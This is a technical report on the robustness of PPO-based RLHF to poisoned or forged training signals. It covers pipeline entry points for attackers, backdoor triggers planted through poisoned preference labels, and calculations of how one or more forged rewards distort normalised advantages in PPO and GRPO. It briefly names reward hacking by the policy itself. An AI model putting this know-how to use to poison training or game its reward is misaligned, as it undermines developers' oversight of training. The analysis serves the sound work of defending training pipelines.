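# Robustness of PPO in RLHF against manipulation of the training signal

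## What does PPO do in RLHF, and where could an attacker interfere?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their preferences as scores, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The classic algorithm for this last step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers began applying RLHF to language models around 2019, and the release of ChatGPT made it widely known, as Lambert (2026) recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

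PPO uses scores as given and has no mechanism for distinguishing honest judgements from falsified ones. The training signal is everything that determines the size and direction of an update: the prompts, the answers, the rewards and the quantities that the training program computes from them. Someone who corrupts part of this signal may change what the model learns without editing its weights directly. How well the attack works depends largely on which part is corrupted, so this section first describes the pipeline.

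### From pretrained model to reward model

OpenAI's researchers described the standard recipe for RLHF in their InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, a pretrained model that continues whatever text it receives. Given a question about the capital of France, such a model may well continue with similar questions. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, contractors write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT's dataset for this stage had about 13,000 prompts.

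The result is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The developers also keep a frozen copy, called the reference model, for later use.

The next step is to collect preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test, and had them rank between four and nine answers at a time. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, so one dishonest ranking can produce 36 false labels. However, the training loss averages over those pairs, so the whole ranking carries only the weight of one prompt. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a false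 label can easily pass for honest disagreement.

Preference data can come from sources other than hired staff. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared datasets with labels from human annotators, other language models, and votes on public web posts. The source can matter a lot even when nobody is attacking. They trained TÜLU 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where volunteers compare anonymous models. PPO training on these votes lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 79.4, and DPO, a simpler method explained below, lowered it to 67.3. They attribute the drop to the volunteers generally preferring more toxic answers.

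The developers now train a reward model on the preference data. It is usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced, so that it takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. The standard loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests in which each contestant has a hidden strength and wins in proportion to it. If the strength of an answer is $e^{r}$, the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

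$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and grows when the rejected one scores higher.

This formula limits what an annotator can do. A label records only which response is better, not by how much, so an annotator can't use it to set a particular score, such as 100. For one pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude $1-\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, which never exceeds 1 and comes closest to it when the reward model confidently ranks the pair opposite to the label. Adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so developers have to choose the zero point. OpenAI shifted the scores so that the contractors' own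 demonstrations averaged 0, while the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) normalized scores to mean 0 and variance 1.

The last stage, policy optimisation, has this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The policy $\pi$ answers prompts drawn from a set $D$, and training maximizes its average reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence measures how differently the two models distribute probability. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy from settling too early on one kind of answer and keeps its answers near the kind of text on which the reward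 model learned to score.

The second function offers some protection, since a reward model may give almost any score to text unlike its training data. But the penalty measures only distance from the reference model. A harmful change that needs only small shifts in probability incurs little penalty, and one that needs large shifts still raises the objective if the false reward exceeds the penalty.

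### One PPO iteration

PPO for language models runs four models together: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a value model, which predicts the remaining reward at each point in an answer. OpenAI initialised InstructGPT's value model from its reward model, and Lambert describes this as the established practice. Where developers follow it, a corrupted reward model affects training in two ways, because it produces the scores and also shapes the value model's initial predictions, which PPO compares with those scores.

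In this example, which uses invented numbers, the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The policy generates a rollout, which is an answer produced during training for the policy to learn from. This rollout has three tokens: the word "Canberra", a full stop, and a marker that ends the answer. The training program stores the probability that the policy gave each token when generating it.

The reward model then takes the prompt and the full answer and returns a single score, here 1.0, which the program credits to the last token. At every token, the program also subtracts a KL penalty equal to $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for "Canberra" is $0.1\times\ln(0.50/0.40)\approx 0.022$. The two models assign equal probabilities to the other two tokens, so the penalty there is zero.

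| Token | Policy's probability | Reference model's probability | Reward after KL penalty | Value prediction before the token | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.022 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| full stop | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| end marker | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The final column holds the advantage, which is how much better or worse a token did than expected. It sets the direction and the strength of the update. PPO normally computes it by generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

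$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The surprise $\delta_t$ is the reward at token $t$ plus the value model's new prediction, minus its old one. The advantage is the sum of this surprise and all later ones, with less weight on those further ahead. For language models, the discount $\gamma$ is usually 1 and $\lambda$ is often 0.95. In the example, the end marker received a reward of 1.0 where the value model had predicted 0.8, so its advantage is 0.2. The word "Canberra" raised the prediction from 0.4 to 0.7 and received a reward of −0.022, so its surprise is 0.278. Its advantage is that surprise plus 95% of the next token's advantage.

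Although the reward arrives at the last token, the word responsible for it still gets the largest advantage. A false score also enters at one position, and GAE spreads it backwards over the answer, multiplying it by $\lambda$ for each token.

False value predictions can themselves harm training, in a way that depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, PPO uses the value model only as a baseline to subtract from the actual return. Because this baseline depends only on the text so far, its errors add noise to the update without changing its average direction. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the errors can change the average direction too.

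Now the policy itself changes. The program makes one or more passes over the batch and at each step increases this quantity, averaged over tokens:

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of token $a_t$ given the preceding text $s_t$ under the current policy, divided by its probability when it was generated. It starts at 1. Schulman and colleagues suggested $\varepsilon=0.2$, which sets the upper clipping limit at 1.2. If the first pass raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.50 to 0.56, then $\rho_t=1.12$ and the token still contributes to the update. Once the probability passes 0.60, $\rho_t$ exceeds 1.2 and the clipped term makes the objective flat, so the token stops contributing. Its probability may still rise,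 because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms makes clipping one-sided, so PPO ignores a change in the ratio $\rho$ only where that change would improve the objective. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has fallen by more than a fifth. If its probability has risen instead, the full unclipped gradient still pushes it down, however large $\rho$ has become.

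Clipping therefore limits how long a token keeps contributing to the gradient within one round of updates. A false reward affects the update through the advantage, which clipping does not bound. After the last pass, the updated policy becomes the new $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ and the clipping interval re-centers on it, so over a whole run only the KL penalty pulls the policy back toward its starting point.

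Clipping has no effect in many real runs. Lambert notes that developers often take a single gradient step per batch, in which case $\rho$ is still 1 when the update happens. The number of steps can vary even within one project. For its open model Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI used four PPO update iterations per batch for the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters and one for the version with 405 billion. Whether clipping can serve as a safeguard in a particular system therefore depends on this setting.

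### How GRPO, DPO and RLVR differ

Much of the recent research on attacks studies close relatives of PPO, and the results do not necessarily apply to PPO itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, keeps the clipped objective but removes the value model. The policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. One false score therefore also changes the advantages of the other answers in its group. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, and the KL penalty is normally part of the loss instead of the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use reinforcement learning. It replaces the reward model's score in the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, so a false label affects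 the policy directly, without a reward model or fresh rollouts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces annotators' preferences with a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. RLVR does not prescribe an algorithm; the Tülu 3 team ran it with PPO, and DeepSeek ran it with GRPO.

### What an attacker might want, and from where

Poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data to change what a model learns, and attacks on other parts of the training signal can serve the same aims. The least precise aim is general degradation, which makes the model worse at everything. Almost any sufficiently large disturbance can cause it, and ordinary tests have a good chance of detecting it. A targeted bias is narrower and makes the model favour a product, a political position or a type of answer while behaving normally otherwise. A backdoor is narrower still,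 a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) describe an attacker who wants the model to produce harmful answers when the trigger is present and stay safe whenever it is absent, which makes the backdoor hard to find.

Rando and Tramèr's attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and labels answers. The annotator cannot intervene during the PPO stage, because the policy generates new answers and the reward model scores them. The attack therefore has to work through the reward model. The attacker's prompts must also be reused in the PPO stage, so that the policy encounters the trigger and is rewarded for the wrong behaviour. Rando and Tramèr assume that developers reuse these prompts.

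Some RLHF projects draw their PPO prompts from a separate pool of user questions. OpenAI's 31,000 PPO prompts for InstructGPT came only from API users, so a malicious contractor could have corrupted the reward model but would have needed a user account to place a trigger among the PPO prompts. OpenAI also accepted at most 200 prompts per user ID. This limited any single account to roughly 0.6% of the PPO prompts, but a person with many accounts could have exceeded that share.

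Research groups publish datasets, reward models and policy checkpoints for others to build on. Zheng and colleagues, for example, released their reward models partly to spare others the cost of collecting new labels. A malicious supplier of a reward model can attack more directly than someone who manipulates labels, by training the model to return whatever scores the attack requires.

Large systems generate rollouts and compute updates on different machines. Lambert describes a common arrangement in which "actors" run a fast text-generation program while "learners" train the policy and send new weights back. The two programs give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Careful implementations recompute the old probabilities on the learner. Others use the actor's probabilities directly, so a false value distorts $\rho$ before the first update. Recomputing does not fully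 remove the actor's influence, because several widely used training packages multiply each token's update by a correction weight, the learner's probability divided by the actor's. If an actor reports too low a probability, that weight increases, up to a cap (2 in the Allen Institute's package Open Instruct).

The table's entry for annotators follows Rando and Tramèr's threat model. The other entries are based on how data flows through the pipeline. They show what is possible in principle, not how well an attack would work.

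| Entry point | Can alter | Cannot alter | Aims within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators and users | Labels on the answers they see; prompts, where developers collect prompts from them | The policy's answers during PPO; the scores of those answers, except by way of the reward model | Targeted bias; a backdoor if their prompts return in the PPO stage; degradation only with many false labels |
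| Suppliers of prompts and datasets | Which questions occur and how often; in ready-made preference data, also the answers and labels | The rollouts that the policy generates from the prompts; $\beta$, $\varepsilon$ and the update rule | All three with preference data; much less with prompts alone |
| Suppliers of reward models or checkpoints | The score of any answer, including scores that change when a trigger is present; the starting weights of the policy, reference model or value model | The choice of prompts; $\beta$, $\varepsilon$ and the update rule | All three |
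| Machines that generate rollouts | The text that goes to the reward model; the token probabilities they report | The score that an intact reward model gives to that text; the learner's own calculations | Degradation; a bias among answers that score well anyway; a backdoor only if the reward model also favours the planted behaviour |
| Training software | Rewards, penalties, advantages, ratios and the weights themselves | Records and tests on systems outside its reach | All three |
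| The policy itself | Its own answers, and so which behaviours receive a score at all | Prompts, reward model and update rule, unless it gains access to the machines | No outsider's aim; reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend |

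## Why was PPO chosen for RLHF, and how widely is it used now?

PPO was two years old when OpenAI first applied it to language models, and it was attractive because it was stable and easy to program. Methods without a value model, especially GRPO, have since replaced it for much of the training of reasoning models, although direct comparisons do not show that a well-tuned PPO performs worse.

### Why reusing rollouts is a problem

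A language model writes by sampling tokens, and sampling blocks the usual way of training a network. A small change in the weights shifts the token probabilities, but the sampled text either stays the same or jumps to a different word, so the training program cannot differentiate the score through the text. Policy-gradient methods differentiate the probability of the answer instead. For a single prompt $x$:

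$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first step uses the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ to write the gradient as an average over answers sampled from the policy, so the program can estimate it by generating answers and scoring them. Because the reward is only a multiplier, the algorithm never needs its derivative, and the reward can come from a learned model, a person or a software test.

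The estimate is valid only for the current policy, which changes with each update, so strictly the program should discard the batch after one update and generate another. This is wasteful when rollouts take a lot of compute. Lambert describes generation as the bottleneck in training reasoning models, whose answers can run to 100,000 tokens.

Multiplying each advantage by the ratio $\rho$ corrects for the changed policy and allows several updates per batch, but it does not keep the ratio close to 1. Schulman and colleagues tested the effect on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without a limit on the ratio, the average score was −0.39, because one task ended far below the random policy. Clipping with $\varepsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74.

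An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), had already dealt with the instability. It maximises the same ratio-weighted advantage, but under a hard limit $\delta$ on the average KL divergence between the old policy and the new one:

$$\max_\theta\ \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\rho_t\hat A_t\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]\le\delta$$

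TRPO finds each step by approximating the objective with a linear function and the constraint with a quadratic one, then solving the resulting problem with conjugate gradients, an iterative method for large systems of equations. This takes more computation per update than ordinary gradient training. TRPO is also incompatible with dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) and with a policy and value model that share weights. PPO replaces the constraint with clipping, so it can use an ordinary optimiser. Schulman and colleagues say that converting an existing policy-gradient program to PPO takes a few lines of code.

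Simplicity was a large part of the case for PPO from the start. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average reward over the whole of training in 30, but ACER, a considerably more complicated algorithm, had the best final performance in 28, compared with 19 for PPO.

### From robots to ChatGPT

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) traces the combination of a learned reward model and PPO to three OpenAI projects: the fine-tuning experiments of Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, the work of Stiennon and colleagues on summarisation in 2020, and InstructGPT in 2022. PPO was OpenAI's own algorithm, and two of the people who wrote the PPO paper worked on these projects, Alec Radford on the 2019 experiments and John Schulman on InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers probably chose PPO both for its technical fit and because they already knew it.

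When ChatGPT appeared, practitioners generally understood that OpenAI had trained it with a variant of PPO, and according to Lambert many early projects built on that. Xu and colleagues also list Anthropic's Claude among the models trained with PPO. The method changed slightly as it spread. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty coefficient $\beta$ during training, but most later implementations keep it fixed.

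The reuse argument applies only where developers take several gradient steps per batch. In *VAPO*, a ByteDance study, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) collected 8,192 answers at a time for their PPO baseline and split them into mini-batches of 512. The policy is therefore updated 16 times before it generates new answers, and by the last update it may differ noticeably from the policy that wrote the current ones.

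The documented reasons for choosing PPO do not include robustness to attackers. Schulman and colleagues wanted a "robust" algorithm, by which they meant one that succeeds on a variety of problems without hyperparameter tuning. A later survey, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), attributes PPO's position in RLHF to "its simplicity and reliability". Neither work considers falsified rewards.

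### What PPO costs

PPO keeps four models in memory and trains two of them. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) puts the value model's share at 112 gigabytes for a language model with 7 billion parameters, or 16 bytes per parameter including optimiser state. The value model also has to make a prediction for every token and needs its own training step.

PPO also has many settings to tune. Before comparing it with other methods, Kazemnejad and colleagues searched over the number of rollouts per prompt, the batch size, the number of passes over each batch, the sampling temperature, $\lambda$ and $\beta$. They settled on $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.0001$. This $\beta$ is a thousand times smaller than the one in the worked example above, so the PPO configuration they considered best had only a very weak pull toward the reference model.

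Bad settings can make PPO worse than no reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama, a programming model with 34 billion parameters, on problems from the APPS benchmark, and counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed the tests. After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems. PPO with a batch size of 64 cut this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages to a standard range brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. This last change has a drawback when the training signal may be manipulated, because a moving reference model no longer holds the policy near its starting point.

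Yue and colleagues found that PPO failed more completely on long mathematical reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with standard PPO, and it scored only 5% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. Its answers became very short, and it no longer reasoned before replying.

They blame the value model, which they had initialised from a reward model, as is customary. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so the value predictions start out badly biased, and the bias accumulates along the answer. The usual $\lambda=0.95$ makes the problem worse, because a reward at the end of an answer reaches a token 100 positions earlier with a weight of $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$. For most of a long answer, the update therefore depends almost entirely on the value model's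 own predictions.

### The rivals

DPO removes most of this machinery, and by 2024 it held many of the best results on academic benchmarks. Xu and colleagues argue that it pays for this with weaker control over answers that the preference data do not cover. The exact optimum of the RLHF objective has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

so an answer to which the reference model gives no probability cannot gain any, however high its reward. They prove that every policy of this form, with a reward model fitted to the preference data, also minimises DPO's loss, but that the reverse is false. Suppose there are three possible answers, the reference model never gives the third, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first beat the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has probability zero. A policy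 that gives the third answer 90% of the time therefore counts as a perfect solution, although nobody ever judged that answer.

Real language models give no token a probability of exactly zero, so this is an extreme case. But in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer that had not been compared with any other from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers rare. A later section covers how the two methods compare when the preference data are poisoned.

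Xu and colleagues found that PPO had a moderate advantage over DPO in dialogue and a very large one in competitive programming, where the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. The design of the programming comparison somewhat favoured PPO, which received fresh test results on its own programs throughout training, while DPO learned from a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs. But when DPO also learned from newly generated programs, it still scored only 3.2%, against 22.4% for PPO. *MA-RLHF* (2024) reports that DPO beat PPO in dialogue, using the small model Gemma-2B and the same preference dataset as Xu and colleagues, HH-RLHF. Both teams built on the same software, DeepSpeed-Chat, which suggests that the choice of model and settings can determine which method does better.

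Other alternatives to PPO still use reinforcement learning but return to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that PPO builds on. In RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), the policy generates several answers to a prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages (reward minus baseline) are 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3. Because an answer's own reward is not included in its baseline, subtracting the baseline does not change the average direction of the update.

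*Back to Basics* (2024) argues for this simplification. It found that treating the whole answer as one action worked as well as treating every token as a separate action, or slightly better. On summaries of Reddit posts, the simulated win rates against the dataset's original texts were 70.7% and 70.4% respectively. RLOO beat PPO by 10 to 32 percentage points. The size of that gap is uncertain, because *MA-RLHF* found RLOO and PPO about level on the same summarisation task. PPO's results depend heavily on tuning, so a large defeat may partly reflect how well a team configured it.

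GRPO adds PPO's clipping to this kind of group baseline. Lambert says it is appealing because it saves the memory a value model would occupy and avoids the need to train one, which researchers have no settled method for doing. It also suits problems with checkable answers, where generating many attempts at one question is natural.

The table collects the direct comparisons. VAPO is a modified PPO, described below, and DAPO is a descendant of GRPO.

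| Source | Model and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, dialogue | GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30% |
| Xu and colleagues | Code Llama 34B, CodeContests | PPO 22.4%, DPO 0.0%, supervised fine-tuning alone 15.2% |
| *MA-RLHF* | Gemma-2B, dialogue | DPO ahead of PPO |
| *MA-RLHF* | Gemma-2B, summarisation | RLOO level with PPO, DPO no better than PPO |
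| *Back to Basics* | Pythia, summarisation | RLOO's win rate 10.3 points above PPO's |
| *Back to Basics* | Llama, dialogue | RLOO's win rate 32.1 points above PPO's |
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | Standard PPO 5, GRPO 47, DAPO 50, VAPO 60 |

### Is the value model worth keeping?

In theory, a value model should help by showing which step of a long solution went wrong, whereas GRPO and RLOO give every token in an answer the same credit. Yue and colleagues designed VAPO to gain this benefit by fixing weaknesses in PPO. They trained the value model on answers from a fixed policy before they began training the policy. They also used $\lambda=1$ for the value model's training targets and increased the policy's $\lambda$ with answer length.

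Removing any one of these three repairs lowered VAPO's score, from 60 to 11 without the preliminary training, to 33 without the separate $\lambda$, and to 45 without the adjustment for length. The comparison with DAPO is harder to interpret because some of VAPO's seven modifications have nothing to do with value models. One of them adds a term that makes the policy imitate its own correct answers. Without that term VAPO still scored 54, above DAPO's 50, so the result supports keeping a value model, provided that developers train it properly.

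Kazemnejad and colleagues judged ordinary value models more harshly. They estimated the true chance of success from partial solutions to mathematics problems by having the language model complete each one 256 times. For most of training, the value model did little better than chance at rating the best of five possible next steps highest. Yet its explained variance, the standard measure of a value model's health, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained model. A value model can probably score well on this measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, which is much easier than telling a good step from a bad one within the same problem. Someone monitoring explained variance for signs of trouble could therefore miss poor advantage estimates.

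Their alternative, VinePPO, drops the value model but keeps PPO's finer-grained credit assignment. At each step of a solution, the policy generates nine extra continuations, and their average reward serves as the value estimate. This makes each iteration up to five times slower, but VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and about two thirds of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model.

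More recent work suggests that whether PPO or GRPO performs better depends on the task and the amount of data. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared the two at increasing batch sizes. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, GRPO did better at batch sizes of 16 and above in some settings, but in others PPO was still ahead at the largest batch tested. GRPO may often catch up because a large batch averages away much of the noise that PPO's value model is meant to reduce.

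### The position in late 2026

GRPO and its descendants are now the usual choice for reasoning models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes GRPO as widely used for them and cites the memory and computation that PPO's value model requires. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* still calls PPO the main algorithm for RLHF itself. Nobody outside the largest companies can measure PPO's share exactly, because much of the leading research is hidden inside them, as Lambert notes.

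Among published recipes, InstructGPT and Tülu 3 use PPO, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1 use GRPO. Two newer algorithms in Lambert's textbook come from organisations that train very large mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. In these models, the probability ratio of a single token can be erratic. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) therefore computes one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimisation) uses the ratio as a weight and caps it, but every token still contributes to the update.

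A security finding about clipping in PPO may not hold for CISPO, or the reverse, because PPO's clipping can stop a token from contributing to the gradient for the rest of a round and CISPO's never does. An attack on GRPO tests the clipped update it shares with PPO, but not the value model, which GRPO lacks.

PPO is still used to train agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, where assigning credit is hardest. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares it with GRPO and with a new method that also trains a value model. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports PPO and GRPO runs on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using software built on the open training library verl. In its PPO runs, the value model started from the same base model as the policy, with no reward model involved. A corrupted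 reward model therefore cannot distort the initial value predictions in this set-up, though false rewards can still reach the value model during training.

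## How far can one false reward move the model?

A PPO program may rescale and clip the reward it gets from the reward model. It then spreads the reward over the tokens, subtracts a baseline and limits the update to the policy's weights. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found that on simulated robots such implementation details often affected the final score more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did.

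Most of the effects of these steps on a forged reward can be calculated from the formulas. Tests with an actual attacker are less common. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) reports some, but they used GRPO with a single update per batch and no clipping. Engstrom's team and others who studied PPO's components separately trained on rewards that had not been tampered with.

### Normalisation and reward clipping

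Suppose a batch contains 64 answers. Of these, 63 have honest rewards with mean 0 and variance 1, and someone has forged the last reward to be 50. Many programs normalise the batch (also called whitening), which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Here the mean is $50/64\approx0.78$ and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{63\cdot 1+50^2}{64}-0.78^2}\approx 6.28.$$

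The forged reward becomes $(50-0.78)/6.28\approx7.8$. All differences between honest rewards shrink to $1/6.28\approx0.16$ of their former size.

Normalisation caps any single forgery in this way. Let $d_1$ be the distance of the forged reward from the batch mean, and $d_2,\dots,d_n$ the distances of the others. All the distances add up to zero, so the honest ones add up to $-d_1$. Their squares have the smallest possible sum when they share this amount equally, so

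$$\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_i d_i^2\ \ge\ \frac1n\Big(d_1^2+\frac{d_1^2}{n-1}\Big)=\frac{d_1^2}{n-1}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{|d_1|}{\sigma}\le\sqrt{n-1}.$$

For 64 answers the cap is 7.94, and a forged reward of 50 already comes close to it. Raising the forged reward to a million would barely increase its effect on that answer, but it would shrink the differences between the honest rewards to a few millionths of their size. An attacker who only wants to stop the model from learning can therefore wipe out a batch's honest signal with one forged reward.

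Clipping the rewards before normalising them prevents most of this damage. If the limit is 5 and all the honest rewards lie within it, the forged reward counts as 5. The standard deviation is then only 1.17, the forged reward normalises to 4.2, and the differences between honest rewards keep 85% of their size. The squares of the 64 normalised values always add up to 64, and clipping reduces the forged reward's share of that total from 96% to 28%.

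Clipping works much better before normalisation than after it, because the outlier causes normalisation to squeeze the other rewards together. Normalisation only shifts and rescales the rewards, so the forged reward stays 50 honest standard deviations from the honest mean. Only clipping changes that relative distance.

| Treatment of the 64 rewards | Forged reward becomes | Honest differences shrink to | Forged reward's distance, in honest standard deviations |
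|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Normalise | 7.8 | 0.16 | 50 |
| Clip at 5, then normalise | 4.2 | 0.85 | 5 |
| Normalise, then clip at 5 | 5 | 0.16 | 32 |
| Normalise by past batches, then clip at 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

PPO-max, the recipe that Zheng and colleagues recommend, normalises each batch of rewards using a running record of past means and variances, then clips the results. The last row of the table shows why this is a sound choice if earlier rewards were honest, since one forged reward can't inflate a standard deviation computed earlier. But the forged reward can enter the record and affect later batches. If the program stores raw rewards, a forged 50 after 6,400 honest rewards raises the recorded standard deviation from 1 to about 1.18, which slightly weakens the honest rewards that follow.

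*Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes implementations that estimate the mean and standard deviation of rewards with the initial policy and keep them fixed throughout PPO training. A false reward then doesn't change how the other rewards are normalized, but its own size has no limit unless the program also clips rewards.

The bound of $\sqrt{n-1}$ also depends on whether $n$ counts answers or tokens. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's summarisation experiments and documented OpenAI's normalisation code. That code normalises rewards across individual tokens, nearly all of which carry only a small KL penalty. Their batches of 512 answers with up to 53 tokens each contain about 27,000 values, so the bound rises from 22.6 to about 165. If the KL penalties are negligible, a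 forged score of 50 is normalised to about 150. An honest score of 1 in the same batch becomes about 3, compared with about 7 in a batch without the forged score.

When token rewards are normalised, a forged score also shrinks the KL penalties in its batch as much as it shrinks the honest scores, which weakens the pull toward the reference model. PPO-max avoids this by adding the KL penalty after normalising and clipping the scores.

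Programs often normalise the advantages as well, sometimes within mini-batches. With answers of equal length and $\lambda=1$, one forged reward in a mini-batch of 32 can produce a normalised advantage of at most 5.6, and it also changes the advantages of the 31 honest answers. In a full batch of 128, the limit is 11.3 and the forged reward affects 127 honest answers.

### When an attacker forges part of a GRPO group

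GRPO normalises rewards within the group of answers to one prompt, so the cap on a single answer's advantage is low. In a group of 16, the cap is 3.9. An attacker may have more effect by forging several rewards in the same group.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the group gets a forged reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so each forged answer has the advantage

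$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

Multiplying by the fraction $p$ gives the combined pull of the forged answers, averaged over the group:

$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The combined pull of the forged answers is greatest, at 0.5, when half the answers are forged. It is already 0.4 when one fifth are forged, because each forged answer gets a larger advantage when there are fewer of them. The honest answers have an equal negative pull, so training pushes the policy away from them as strongly as it pushes it toward the forged ones.

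Dividing by the standard deviation helps an attacker who controls only a few answers. Some versions of GRPO only subtract the mean, and the combined pull is then $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of the group the attacker controls. Controlling one fifth of the group produces 64% of the maximum pull in these versions, compared with 80% in versions that also divide.

The attack is also weaker when honest answers succeed. If 40% of the honest answers also receive a reward of 1, forging one fifth of the group yields a pull of only 0.19, and the successful honest answers get the same positive advantage as the forged ones. Blagoev and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a similar calculation, in which the effect peaks when about half the answers are malicious and falls as the honest models improve.

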